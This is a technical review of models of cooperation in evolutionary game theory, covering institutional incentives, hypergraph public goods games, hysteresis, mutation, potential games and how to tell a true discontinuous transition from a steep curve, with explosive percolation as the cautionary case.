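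For example, let 90 per cent of the games be pairs in which the second contribution adds half as much as the first. The other 10 per cent are triples in which each contribution adds 2.6 times as much as the previous one. The advantage of cooperating is then

0.9[(r/2)(1 − 0.5x) − 1] + 0.1[(r/3)(1 + 1.6x)² − 1].

When few players cooperate, the pairs have the larger effect, and their falling returns stabilise a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Cooperation starts at r = 2.07 and rises smoothly to 69 per cent at r = 2.26. By then, triples in which everyone contributes are common enough for their rising returns to outweigh the pairs' falling returns. The stable mixture merges with an unstable one, both disappear, and cooperation jumps to 100 per cent. If r then falls, full cooperation lasts until r = 2.22, where cooperation drops to 39 per cent.

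Splitting the budget between rewards and fines produces a transition of the same shape, with rewards corresponding to the pairs and fines to the triples.

The paper's simulations use 2,400 players, each in six pairs and two triples on average, with a quarter of the payoff weight on triples and δ = 0.5 for pairs and 1.5 for triples. With these values, cooperation in a well-mixed population rises continuously as r increases from 2.18 to 2.67. A hypergraph on which every player has the same number of games gives almost the same curve. The paper attributes this match to the copying rule, in which a player compares payoffs with one other player, and cautions against treating regular networks and well-mixed populations as equivalent in general.

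On scale-free hypergraphs, where a few players (hubs) belong to many groups, cooperation starts at lower r, some transitions become discontinuous, and several stable states can coexist. If the initial 5 per cent of cooperators are hubs, the population reaches full cooperation at a much lower r than if the initial cooperators are the players with the fewest games. The threshold falls further when players who belong to many pairs also belong to many triples.

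Part of the hubs' influence probably comes from the fact that players in the model add up their earnings from all their games. A hub in a cooperative neighbourhood therefore earns far more than anyone around it, and others copy it. Dividing each player's total by the number of games would remove that advantage.

### When every triple is also linked in pairs

*Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* does divide payoffs in this way. It compares two networks with the same number of pairs and triples. In one, the three players in each triple are also linked in pairs. In the other, the pairs are the same, but the triples consist of players chosen at random.

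The group return in a triple is proportional to the fraction of cooperators raised to a power. With an exponent of 2, the first cooperator adds 11 per cent of the maximum return, the second 33 per cent and the third 56 per cent. With an exponent of 0.5, they add 58, 24 and 18 per cent. An exponent of 2 therefore rewards groups that are already cooperative, as δ above 1 does in the previous game.

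For each case, the paper examines 3,000 final states reached from random starts, at the value of r closest to the transition. With an exponent of 0.5, the final levels of cooperation form one peak at intermediate values on both networks. With an exponent of 2, they form two peaks on the network with random triples, one near full defection and one near full cooperation. They spread broadly on the network where the members of every triple are also linked in pairs.

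A rough calculation helps to interpret the two peaks. In a well-mixed population where each player has four pairs and three triples, the averages in the simulations, an exponent of 2 and the paper's weight on triples make both full defection and full cooperation stable for r between 2.33 and 3.18. The tipping fraction is 50 per cent at r = 2.69, close to the simulated peaks at r = 2.75. If random starts contain about as many cooperators as defectors, the position of the simulated transition therefore depends on the starting level of cooperation, as it can under a shared fine.

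The paper also tests chosen starting positions for the first cooperators. On the network with random triples, cooperation rarely survives when 10 to 20 per cent of players start as cooperators, wherever they are placed. From 30 to 50 per cent, the chance that cooperation spreads to more than 85 per cent of the population rises steeply, especially if the first cooperators belong to many triples. A critical cluster is needed here too, but because random triples connect distant players, a successful cluster quickly spreads through the whole network.

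With triples linked in pairs, the same small groups of cooperators survive much more often when their members belong to many triples, but they rarely take over. Cooperators get support from overlapping groups nearby, which protects their cluster but also keeps it from spreading. Runs with similar levels of cooperation can therefore end with cooperators in different places.

Breaking the link between triples and pairs restores the two outcomes. When each triple has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, the final states still spread broadly. They begin to separate at 10 per cent and form two clear clusters at 20 per cent. The results are similar if a triple produces a return only when all three members cooperate. An abrupt jump in this game therefore needs both rising returns and enough long-range groups to spread cooperation between neighbourhoods.

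### Incentives on hypergraphs

Punishment and group structure can reinforce each other, although models that combine them do not all produce jumps. *Punishment Induces Secondary Cooperation within Structured Populations Facing Social Dilemmas* models players who take part in pair and group games at the same time, and adds punishment. Both mild and severe punishment increased cooperation, even when punishers lost more than the players they punished. In finite populations, small groups tended to suppress cooperation and large groups to promote it. Punishment also increased cooperation on three real networks. These results do not settle whether punishment produces a gradual or an abrupt transition, because cooperation could increase either way.

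*Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (2026), by Wei, Xiong and colleagues, models a mechanism closer to a reward for good conduct. Each group plays either a rich game or a slightly poorer one, and is less likely to play the rich game next if it contains defectors. A sensitivity parameter determines how strongly defectors reduce that chance. At zero sensitivity, even groups full of defectors get the rich game.

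Raising the sensitivity makes the rise in cooperation steeper. When cooperation is barely viable, mixed groups no longer play the rich game, so cooperators need a higher multiplication factor to survive. Higher sensitivity also gives cooperative groups a larger advantage once cooperation is well established, which helps them grow and lowers the multiplication factor needed for full cooperation.

The feedback resembles that of a shared fine, because each cooperator is worth more in a group with more cooperators. The curves steepen, but they do not establish a discontinuity. They come from populations of 1,000 players and are averaged over at least 30 runs near the critical values, which can hide a jump.

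### Copying, clusters and memory

Even a two-player game can have hysteresis on a network if the copying rule lets clusters persist. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in changing environments*, studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 1 when both cooperate, a defector earns b against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Players copied only neighbours who earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The researchers slowly lowered and raised b in populations of 120,000 players, letting the population settle at each value.

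On random networks where players had different numbers of neighbours, cooperation depended on whether b was rising or falling, but only after the population had come very close to full cooperation or full defection, with a remaining minority of about 0.2 per cent, or 240 players. If b turned back earlier, cooperation retraced its path, as it always did on networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours.

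The level of cooperation can depend on whether b is rising or falling because of how clusters of cooperators break up and merge. When b rises from near full cooperation, the cooperators who never switch form one giant cluster, which resists defectors until b reaches about 1.16. It then breaks up into roughly 160 clusters at b = 1.23. By b = 1.8, little remains except one very small cluster. When b falls again, this cluster is too small to grow much until b is about 1.6, so cooperation stays below its earlier level. Between b = 1.5 and b = 1.23, cooperation is the same whether b is rising or falling. Below 1.23 the levels differ again, because small clusters merge more slowly than the giant one broke apart.

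This hysteresis loop closes in the middle, unlike the loop under a shared fine, and the population's history affects its current state through the position and size of its clusters. Hysteresis on a network therefore does not require the two uniform states of a bistable jump.

Scale-free networks, which have a few hubs with very many links, seemed mostly reversible at first, with only about 5 per cent showing strong hysteresis. When the researchers prevented the last few cooperators or defectors from disappearing, so that the population could approach both extremes without getting stuck there, every network showed strong hysteresis. The 5 per cent figure therefore mostly reflected how close each run came to the extremes.

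The copying rule makes this memory possible. A cooperator who always earns more than nearby defectors never switches, so a cluster can last indefinitely. Under the Fermi rule, by contrast, players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, so cooperators at the edge of a cluster can always switch to defection. The memory should then fade, although it could still outlast a simulation.

Players may also learn from their own experience instead of copying others. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), players use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each player keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. The situation is the player's last action and the number of other group members who contributed in the last round. Players usually choose the action with the higher estimate and occasionally try the other.

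Each player on a lattice starts a group of five with four neighbours and joins the groups that those neighbours start. A player can cooperate in one group and defect in another. Cooperation appears at r = 2.67, rises sharply to an intermediate level and rises sharply again near r = 4.0. When players instead copy one another by the Fermi rule, cooperation takes hold only at about r = 4.8.

Between the two sharp rises, players who contribute in most of their groups alternate with players who mostly free-ride, forming a chessboard pattern on the lattice. This pattern helps cooperation appear at the first rise but hinders the second, because the half of the players who mostly free-ride must start contributing before cooperation can become high. Under copying rules, by contrast, clusters survive by keeping cooperators together.

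The evidence that the second rise is a discontinuity is weak. A jump smoothed by small population size should become steeper as the population grows, but on lattices with an even number of players, the level of cooperation near r = 4.0 hardly changed with size. On lattices with an odd number of players, cooperation rose with size below r = 4.0 and fell with size above it, so the curve became flatter instead of steeper. A simple explanation is that the chessboard pattern cannot fit evenly on a lattice with an odd number of rows whose opposite edges join, and the resulting flaws matter less as the lattice grows.

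## How far the comparison with phase transitions in physics holds

Most of the terms that physicists use for a transition such as the freezing of water have a counterpart in models of cooperation.

| Term in physics | In water | In models of cooperation | Where the match weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter | Density | Cooperation level x | x can stay the same while one kind of cooperator replaces another |
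| Control parameter | Temperature | Fine, budget or factor r | The population can shift the threshold itself |
| Metastable state | Supercooled water | Full defection when the fine is just below the upper threshold | Mutation shortens the range in which it lasts |
| Nucleation | A crystal large enough to grow | Cooperators above the tipping fraction | In a well-mixed population the "crystal" has no location |
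| Infinite-size limit | A sample with very many molecules | Infinitely many players | Some jumps also need a mutation rate of zero |
| Free energy | Determines which state is more stable | A potential, in some games | Most of the models have none |

In *Phase Transition in Evolutionary Games*, an early attempt at the comparison, Cao and Hwa pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma on a grid has no temperature and no order parameter in the usual sense. They measured how unevenly cooperators cluster on a grid of 120 by 120 players when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is between 1.8 and 2, and found an exponent of 1.23 ± 0.15. This is compatible with the 1.304 that a standard theory of phase transitions predicts, but the test is weak because a textbook model of a magnet gives values from 1.0 to 1.5.

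Later researchers used the cooperation level as the order parameter. This works well with two strategies, but it misses Perc's jump from second-order free-riders to punishers, where cooperation barely changes. For that jump, the order parameter has to be the share of punishers.

### Punishment by individuals in a well-mixed population

Hintze and Adami worked out the comparison in detail for a model that has no institution. Players in a well-mixed population play the self-returning game in groups of five, with c = 1, and punish defectors themselves. Each punisher takes 0.2 from every defector in the group and pays 0.05 per defector. If a share p of the population punishes, a defector expects to lose 0.8p. Cooperating costs 1 − r/5 net, so it pays when r exceeds

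5 − 4p.

The critical factor is 5 without punishers, 3 if half the players punish and 1 if all of them do.

They tested the formula with 1,024 simulated players. Each has one gene for the probability of cooperating and another for the probability of punishing. In every round, copies of successful players replace 2 per cent of the population, and each copied gene has a 2 per cent chance of mutating to a random value. After 500,000 rounds, the researchers traced one player's ancestors and averaged the genes along that line, leaving out the beginning and end.

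In one set of runs, every player had the same fixed probability p of punishing. The value of r at which players cooperated half the time matched 5 − 4p for all five probabilities tested, from 0 to 1. For groups of nine, the formula gives 9 − 7.2p, but the paper prints 10 − 8p, apparently in error.

These runs do not test for hysteresis. If cooperators and defectors punish equally often, the advantage of cooperating is r/5 − 1 + 0.8p at every fraction of cooperators x, so neither strategy has an advantage when r = 5 − 4p. The transition became steeper as p increased, which Hintze and Adami attribute to an unstable equilibrium created by punishment. But no such equilibrium exists when everyone punishes equally often. A likelier cause is that players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. At the critical r, with half the players cooperating, the average payoff is 2 when nobody punishes and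 −0.5 when everyone does. The simulation adds a constant to make negative payoffs usable, and a given payoff gap makes a larger relative difference when everyone punishes.

Hysteresis requires the share of punishers to depend on the level of cooperation. In the simulations, defectors who punished others disappeared quickly because they both paid and received punishment. If only cooperators punish, each with probability π, the advantage of cooperating becomes

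r/5 − 1 + 0.8πx − 0.2π(1 − x).

The third term is the expected fine on a defector, and the last is what a cooperator pays to punish.

| Probability that a cooperator punishes, π | Full cooperation is stable above r = | Full defection is stable below r = | Tipping fraction at r = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.30 |

Punishment protects defection as well as cooperation. Above r = 5, a lone cooperator who never punished would do better than the defectors, but one who punishes has to pay to fine everyone else in the group.

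When the punishment gene could evolve, the probabilities of cooperating and punishing both fell to zero at r = 3. At r = 4, players cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and punished about 20 per cent of the time. At r = 5, cooperation was almost complete and players punished about 40 per cent of the time. Punishing barely lowers a player's payoff when there is hardly anyone to punish, so the gene drifts at random towards an average of one half.

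In physics, the experimenter sets the temperature and the freezing point stays fixed, but here the critical r depends on p, the share of punishers, which changes as the population evolves. Once defectors are rare, p can drift down by chance, which raises the critical r and lets defectors return. Punishers then regain their advantage. Hintze and Adami therefore expect populations near the threshold to alternate between periods of cooperation and defection.

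They also raised r slowly and then lowered it, averaging 100 runs. As r fell, the population switched from cooperation to defection near r = 4.15, which corresponds to p = 0.21 in the formula. As r rose, defection lasted far beyond that point. The population's state at a given r therefore depends on its history, as it does for supercooled water at a given temperature.

The loop probably combines true hysteresis with a delay in the population's response. A smaller loop appeared even without punishment, where theory predicts a neutral step and no hysteresis. With mutation and no punishment, the population has only one equilibrium at each r, so the smaller loop must come from delay. Near r = 5 the two strategies earn almost the same, so the population adjusts slowly as r changes. Delay may also explain some of the larger loop. Cooperation collapsed at r = 4.15, well before r fell to 3, the value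 in the table at which full cooperation would lose its stability if cooperators punished half the time. The steady supply of mutant defectors probably made the collapse happen earlier.

### What mutation does to a jump

In the same simulations without punishment, cooperation began to rise well before r = 5 and passed 50 per cent near that value. It rose more steeply with 1 per cent mutation than with 2 per cent. Hintze and Adami compare mutants to impurities in a crystal, which can smooth out an abrupt transition. The comparison is loose, since impurities stay in place while mutants keep appearing and dying out.

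The replicator equation gives a more exact account if players also switch strategy at random at a rate μ:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D) + μ(1 − 2x).

When everyone defects, the first term is zero and the second is μ, so cooperation rises and full defection is no longer an equilibrium. Full cooperation is no longer one either. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* proves that, without incentives, exactly one equilibrium remains when μ is above zero. This equilibrium lies below 50 per cent cooperation whenever r is less than n.

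Mutation turns the neutral step at r = 5 into a smooth curve even in an infinite population. At μ = 0.01, cooperation is 10 per cent at r = 4.56, 50 per cent at r = 5 and 90 per cent at r = 5.44. At μ = 0.001, it rises from 10 to 90 per cent between r = 4.96 and r = 5.04. A neutral step is therefore discontinuous only in the limit of zero mutation.

The bistable jump under a shared fine is more robust. With n = 5 and a net cost of 1, the same equation gives these loops as the budget I rises and falls:

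| Mutation rate μ | Upward jump at I = | Cooperation just before it | Collapse at I = | Cooperation just before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 10% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 22% | 0.34 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 32% | 0.41 | 80% |

The loop closes at about μ = 0.24, and beyond that cooperation rises continuously with the fine. There are three equilibria within the loop, two stable and one at the tipping fraction between them, and a single equilibrium outside it. Shared rewards always give a single equilibrium. When the budget is large enough to overcome defection, fines sustain more cooperation than rewards (99.8 per cent against 98.1 per cent at I = 1.5 and μ = 0.01).

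The paper finds up to four equilibria because it includes a second kind of mutation, errors in copying, which occur in proportion to the payoff of the player being copied. If fines make defectors' payoffs negative, the formula gives a negative number of errors. In a population of defectors, it can then push the share of cooperators below zero, and the cases with zero, two or four equilibria arise only when this happens. Adding a large enough constant to every payoff removes the problem without changing selection, and leaves one or three equilibria, as with random switching.

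### Population size and the time spent waiting

A finite population without mutation can lose a strategy permanently. *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* (Adami, Schossau and Hintze, 2014) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. The replicator equation predicts endless cycles, but in a simulation of 1,024 players one strategy eventually took over, and which one was a matter of chance. Physicists call such a final state absorbing. Full defection and full cooperation are both absorbing when players only copy one another, whereas ice can always melt. Even the stable mixture under shared rewards eventually ends at one of the two extremes, although this can take extremely long.

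Mutation brings back lost strategies. If mutants are so rare that each one dies out or takes over before the next appears, the population is nearly always uniform and switches between the two extremes. Adami and colleagues put the upper limit for this at a mutation rate of roughly one divided by the square of the population size, or about one in a million for 1,000 players. Hintze and Adami used a mutation rate of 2 per cent, at which many mutants are present at any time.

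In both regimes, a finite population given unlimited time visits every possible level of cooperation, so its long-run average level of cooperation changes smoothly with the fine. The comparison with physics holds here, because a finite magnet also eventually reverses its direction.

The waiting time changes with size differently in a well-mixed population than in water. Under a shared fine, for example, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a well-mixed population shrinks exponentially as the population grows. In water the critical crystal has a fixed size, so a larger sample freezes sooner. The same is true of critical clusters of cooperators on a plane. Hintze and Adami speak of nucleation in their model, but in a well-mixed population the critical group grows with the population.

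Over unlimited time, the two states can be compared by how much time the population spends in each. Economists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time spent there does not fall to zero as mutation becomes vanishingly rare. Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, developed the idea in 1993. To apply it, one counts the simultaneous mutations needed to leave each state.

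Water at a given pressure has a single melting point, but the equivalent point in these games depends on how players learn and whom they meet. With a shared fine, n = 5 and c = 1, suppose players always switch to the strategy with the higher payoff except when they mutate. The population leaves full defection when enough players mutate to bring the share of cooperators up to the tipping fraction, and it leaves full cooperation when enough mutate to bring the share below it. Cooperation is therefore stochastically stable when the tipping fraction is below one half, which requires a budget I above 0.52. The corresponding threshold is 0.44 when players copy by the Fermi rule, and on a plane the boundary between cooperators and defectors reverses direction at 0.47. At a budget of 0.48, a population that switches to the higher payoff spends nearly all its time defecting, while one that copies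 by the Fermi rule spends nearly all its time cooperating.

### When a game has an energy

Water has one melting point because its free energy, a quantity that combines energy and disorder, is lower for ice below that point and lower for liquid above it. Players in a game each follow their own payoff, so there may be no single quantity that all their choices change in the same direction.

Potential games are the exception. In these games, when any one player switches strategy, a single function of everyone's strategies, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Every game with two strategies and identical players has a potential. It is the sum of what each player in a group gains as they switch to cooperation one at a time, starting from full defection. Under the shared fine with n = 5 and c = 1, the sum after all five have switched is 5(2.283I − 1), which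 is zero at I = 0.44, the threshold for the Fermi rule.

The comparison also depends on the learning rule. Under the logit rule, a player compares what each strategy would earn in its current surroundings and chooses the better one with a probability that depends on the difference. *Evolutionary games on graphs* proves that, in a potential game, this rule leads to the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system at a fixed temperature. The energy corresponds to minus the potential, and the temperature to the noise level K. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) credits the economist Blume with first noticing this.

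The comparison with water is almost exact under the logit rule. Players can pick a strategy that nobody uses, so there are no absorbing states. Noise also shifts the equilibria, unlike under the Fermi copying rule in a well-mixed population. For a shared fine in an infinite well-mixed population, the hysteresis loop runs from I = 0.2 to I = 1 at zero noise and from I = 0.35 to I = 0.59 at K = 0.2. The loop closes at K of about 0.60. At higher noise, cooperation rises continuously with I, much as the difference between liquid and vapour vanishes above a critical temperature.

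Using the wrong quantity as the energy gives the wrong transition point. Adami and Hintze (2017), in *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, studied players in a ring who play the public goods game in groups of three with their neighbours. When they maximised the population's total payoff, cooperation took over at r = 1. When they maximised one player's payoff at a time, they recovered the game's actual threshold, r = 3. The results differ because each switch to cooperation adds r − 1 to the total payoff but only r/3 − 1 to the payoff of the player who switches, and the potential changes by the second amount.

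The resulting curve is smooth. If β is the strength of selection (1/K), the share of cooperators is

1 / (1 + exp[−β(r/3 − 1)]),

and simulations with 1,024 players matched it closely. At β = 5, cooperation climbs from 10 per cent at r = 1.7 to 90 per cent at r = 4.3. A longer ring would not make the curve steeper, because the gain from cooperating is the same whatever the neighbours do, so each player behaves like a separate magnet in an outside field. Adami and Hintze call this a phase transition, but the curve becomes a step only when the noise falls to zero, whereas a true phase transition also occurs with noise.

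They also describe punishment as a magnetic field that aligns the players, and suggest that this explains hysteresis. But their formula with punishment gives only one level of cooperation for each r, so it cannot produce a hysteresis loop. A field alone does not cause hysteresis in a magnet. The magnet's parts must also influence one another, as players do when a defector's fine depends on how many others punish. *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) maps the game with punishment onto the same magnet model differently and presents its mapping as the correct one. Physicists thus disagree about the energy even for this simple game.

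Many of the models with more than two strategies have no potential. When strategies replace one another in a cycle, as free-riders, punishers and defectors can on a lattice, the population returns to where it began, so no quantity can rise at every step. Copying is an obstacle to the comparison even in a potential game, because it creates absorbing states, which a system in thermal equilibrium does not have. The games therefore more closely resemble physics models of systems that never reach equilibrium, such as a spreading epidemic.

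*Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) models players on a ring who change strategy either alone or in coalitions. A coalition acts only if no member loses and at least one gains. Cooperation persists above a critical threshold that depends on how readily players collaborate and on the benefit of cooperation. The transition is continuous for some values of these two quantities and discontinuous (abrupt) for others.

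### Noise in space can smooth a jump

Equations for well-mixed populations can predict a jump that disappears once chance and distance enter the model. Villa Martín, Bonachela and colleagues (2015), in *Eluding catastrophic shifts*, showed this with a general model of an ecosystem, such as vegetation in a dry region, that is either active or dead. The density ρ of vegetation changes at each place at the rate

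aρ + 2ρ² − ρ³,

where a is the control parameter. The middle term represents plants that help one another to grow, and plays the same part as a fine that bites harder as cooperation spreads. Without noise, both the active and the dead state are stable for a between −1 and 0.

They then placed the model on a two-dimensional grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 sites, let vegetation spread to neighbouring sites and added random fluctuations from births and deaths. With moderate noise the transition remained discontinuous, but both states were stable only for a between about −0.98 and −0.95. When half the grid began active and half dead, the border between them stood still at one value of a, as the border between ice and water does at the melting point.

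Quadrupling the noise strength made the transition continuous, at a = −0.708. Cutting the rate of spread to a tenth also made it continuous, at a = −0.524. Letting conditions vary from place to place had the same effect. Near the threshold, activity followed the power laws of a well-known class of continuous transitions, and there was no sign of two competing states.

This matters for cooperation because a lattice with four neighbours per player has strong chance effects and slow mixing. But the result does not carry over directly, because Villa Martín and colleagues' model has one absorbing state, extinction, whereas games in which players only copy have two and games with mutation have none. Several lattice models of punishment keep their jumps despite noisy copying. The title of *Demographic noise can promote abrupt transitions in ecological systems* (2021) indicates that noise may even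 have the reverse effect. So whether a jump survives on a network has to be checked for each model.

### Six routes from defection to cooperation

A classification by stability avoids the question of energy. Helbing and Lozano (2009), in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, divide two-player games in a well-mixed population into four types, according to whether a lone cooperator among defectors gains by cooperating and whether a lone defector among cooperators gains by defecting.

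| Does a lone cooperator gain? | Does a lone defector gain? | Game | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | Full defection |
| Yes | Yes | Snowdrift game | Stable mixture |
| No | No | Stag hunt | Bistable |
| Yes | No | Harmony game | Full cooperation |

An incentive changes the payoffs and so moves the population from one game to another. The six routes, with examples from the institutional models, are:

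1. From the prisoner's dilemma straight to the harmony game. Cooperation jumps from 0 to 100 per cent in a neutral step, as it does with a fixed fine per defector.
2. From the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt. Full cooperation becomes stable, but the population reaches it only if a disturbance exceeds the tipping fraction. A shared fine between c/n and c has this effect.
3. From the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game. Cooperation rises continuously to an intermediate level, as with a shared reward between c/n and c.
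4. Through the snowdrift game to the harmony game. A shared reward that grows past c produces a continuous rise to full cooperation.
5. Through the stag hunt to the harmony game. A shared fine that grows past c produces a jump with hysteresis.
6. Through the snowdrift and harmony games to the stag hunt. The population first reaches full cooperation and then keeps it, although it could not get there from defection under the final payoffs. An authority could follow this route by raising a shared reward past c and then replacing it with a smaller shared fine.

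Punishment by individuals moves a prisoner's dilemma towards the stag hunt. Helbing and Lozano found that it also makes a lone cooperator worse off, because cooperators bear its cost. This is why defection can remain stable above r = 5 in Hintze and Adami's model, where increasing r follows route 5.

The six routes change only the stability of full defection and full cooperation, which Helbing and Lozano call equilibrium selection. Mutation, which shifts the equilibria themselves, is equilibrium displacement. A third possibility, equilibrium creation, adds new equilibria while full defection stays stable and full cooperation unstable. Their example is group pressure that is strongest when everyone defects and fades as cooperation spreads. If the net cost of cooperating is 1 and K now stands for the strength of the pressure, the advantage of cooperating is

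2Kx(1 − x) − 1.

The hypergraph game of Civilini and colleagues has the same form, but the share of three-player games replaces group pressure. Here the stable mixture and the tipping fraction appear at K = 2. As K grows, a population of defectors still needs a disturbance to escape, but a smaller one.

The six routes assume that the advantage of cooperating changes linearly with x, so there is at most one mixed equilibrium. Splitting a budget evenly between rewards and fines breaks this assumption. Once I exceeds 0.33, a lone cooperator gains and a lone defector loses, as in a harmony game, but a stable mixture keeps the population from full cooperation until I reaches 0.52.

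### Phase transitions in costs and welfare

Some papers on institutional incentives use "phase transition" in a different sense. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) calculates what an institution spends in the model that Nguyen and colleagues later used, with a fixed reward or fine θ per player and very rare mutations. The calculation covers spending from when a mutant appears until the population is uniform again, so it leaves out the rewards the institution would keep paying once everyone cooperates.

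For a population of 50 with n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the cost of rewards rises steadily with θ when the strength of selection, β, is below 7.016. Above that value, the cost rises, falls and rises again. This change in the shape of the curve is the phase transition. The cooperation level changes smoothly with θ on both sides of the transition, without a jump, and is 50 per cent at θ = 0.449.

The hump in cost occurs because the two strategies earn almost the same when θ is close to the net cost of cooperating, so neither takes over quickly and the institution keeps paying while the population drifts. In the limit of very strong selection, a reward of exactly 0.449 costs about 5,000 per episode, against about 2,500 just below that value and 3,100 just above it.

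A larger reward can therefore cost the institution less. In Duong and Han's example, where a population of three plays a two-player game and β = 10, the smallest reward that achieves 70 per cent cooperation is 1.94, which costs 26.4. A reward of 2.16 achieves more cooperation and costs 25.6. If the institution needs only 25 per cent cooperation, the cheapest reward is 1.85, so the cheapest reward jumps as the target rises.

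Nguyen and colleagues use the term in the same way for the curve of social welfare, which can go from a single trend to a peak and a trough as selection becomes stronger. They describe this change around the threshold as "gradual and continuous, rather than abrupt". The best incentive can still jump, because a second peak can grow slowly until it is higher than the first.

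## How to tell a real discontinuity from a steep curve

A simulation produces a finite number of points, each from a finite population after a finite time, so a steep continuous curve and a real gap can look identical on a plot. Network scientists learned this between 2009 and 2011, when most of them confused the two in the same transition.

### Explosive percolation

Percolation starts with n separate nodes, and the modeller adds random links between them one at a time. Linked nodes form clusters. Once there are more than n/2 links, the largest cluster contains a nonzero share of all nodes even when n is very large, and this share rises continuously from zero as links are added. In 2000 Dimitris Achlioptas proposed a variant in which the computer draws two random links at each step and adds only one. Under the "product rule", it multiplies the sizes of the two clusters that each link would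 join and adds the link with the smaller product. This slows the growth of large clusters and moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.888 links per node.

In 2009 Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer reported in *Science* that the product rule produces a discontinuous transition, which they called explosive percolation. They claimed "conclusive numerical evidence" (quoted in *Critical behavior of two-choice rules*, 2023). Their simulations suggested that the largest cluster grows from at most √n nodes to at least n/2 while the computer adds at most 2n^(2/3) links. With 67 million nodes, the cluster would grow from 8,000 nodes to 34 million while the computer adds 330,000 links, or half a per cent of n. This percentage shrinks as n grows, so the curve seems to approach a vertical line. According to *Explosive Percolation is Continuous, but with Unusual Finite Size Behavior* (Grassberger,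 Christensen and colleagues, 2011), all but one of the papers that followed accepted the jump.

Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, proved that there is no jump. Their theorem covers every rule that chooses among a fixed number of random nodes at each step. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a cluster with a fixed share of the nodes appears all at once at some threshold. About n/k links earlier, many nodes must already belong to clusters of at least k nodes, because each step can merge only a few clusters.
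2. A cluster of about k nodes usually survives for about n/k more links, because a random draw rarely hits it. If many nodes were in clusters of about this size, a fixed share of them would still be there at the threshold.
3. This cannot happen at very many different sizes k, because the surviving shares would add up to more than 100 per cent. So for some large k, nearly all these nodes must be in clusters much larger than k.
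4. Clusters that large merge into a giant one well before the supposed threshold, which contradicts the first step.

The simulations misled people because the curve is very steep near the threshold. In *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) studied a closely related rule and found that the largest cluster's share grows as the distance from the threshold to the power 0.0555. Halving that share requires moving about 260,000 times closer to the threshold. In Szabó and Tőke's prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where the exponent is 0.56, moving 3.4 times closer is enough for a halving.

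da Costa and colleagues simulated two billion nodes and still could not exclude a jump of up to 5 per cent. With 10^18 nodes, the first link past the threshold would already produce a cluster of about 10 per cent. They argued for continuity from equations for an infinite network, but Riordan and Warnke objected that this argument assumes a continuous transition at the start.

The theorem does not cover rules in which the number of candidate links grows with the network. *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019) explains that even growth as slow as log(log N) can allow a real jump. For 10^18 nodes, log(log N) is only 3.7, so no simulation could distinguish such a rule from one with the number of candidates fixed at four.

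### Scanning up and down

A scan starts at one end of the parameter range, for example with a low fine and a population of defectors. The researcher runs the model until cooperation settles, records the level, raises the fine slightly and continues from the state just reached. At the top of the range, the researcher lowers the fine in the same way. If the two curves differ, the population's state depends on its history. A few players must keep choosing strategies at random, because a population that has lost all its cooperators otherwise stays at zero cooperation even when cooperating gives the higher payoff. The two curves would then differ even if the transition were continuous.

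Slow adjustment can also produce a loop. The self-returning game with n = 5 and a mutation rate of 0.01 has a single equilibrium at every r. Yet if r changes by 0.001 per unit of time, cooperation passes 50 per cent at about r = 5.05 as r rises and at about 4.95 as it falls. At a tenth of that speed, the loop is ten times narrower. Under a shared fine with the same mutation rate, the loop in a very large well-mixed population always spans at least the range from I = 0.26 to 0.82, however slow the scan. Repeating a scan at several speeds therefore distinguishes delay from bistability. Hintze and Adami's scan needed this check because they found a loop even without punishment, where theory predicts none.

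A transition without a hysteresis loop can still be discontinuous. A neutral step is discontinuous but has no hysteresis. On a lattice, a slow scan can also close the loop of a bistable jump, because critical clusters have time to form. Some processes cannot be scanned downward at all, such as explosive percolation, which only adds links.

Averaging over runs can also make a jump look like a steep curve. The curves in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* are averages over 100 runs, with r changing in steps of 0.02. If the runs jump at slightly different values of r, the average changes gradually. Plotting the value of r at which each run jumps would avoid this.

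### One peak or two

For the second test, the researcher fixes the parameter close to the transition, runs the model many times and plots how often each final level of cooperation occurs. If the transition is continuous, the plot usually has a single peak, which moves as the parameter changes. If it is discontinuous, the plot has two peaks with few runs between them. As the parameter changes, one peak grows and the other shrinks, but both stay roughly in place.

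Explosive percolation passes this test although it is continuous. *The Nature of Explosive Percolation Phase Transition* (Tian and Shi, 2010) reports two clear peaks in networks of 1,024 to 16,384 nodes. As the networks grew, the valley between the peaks deepened, but both peaks also moved towards zero.

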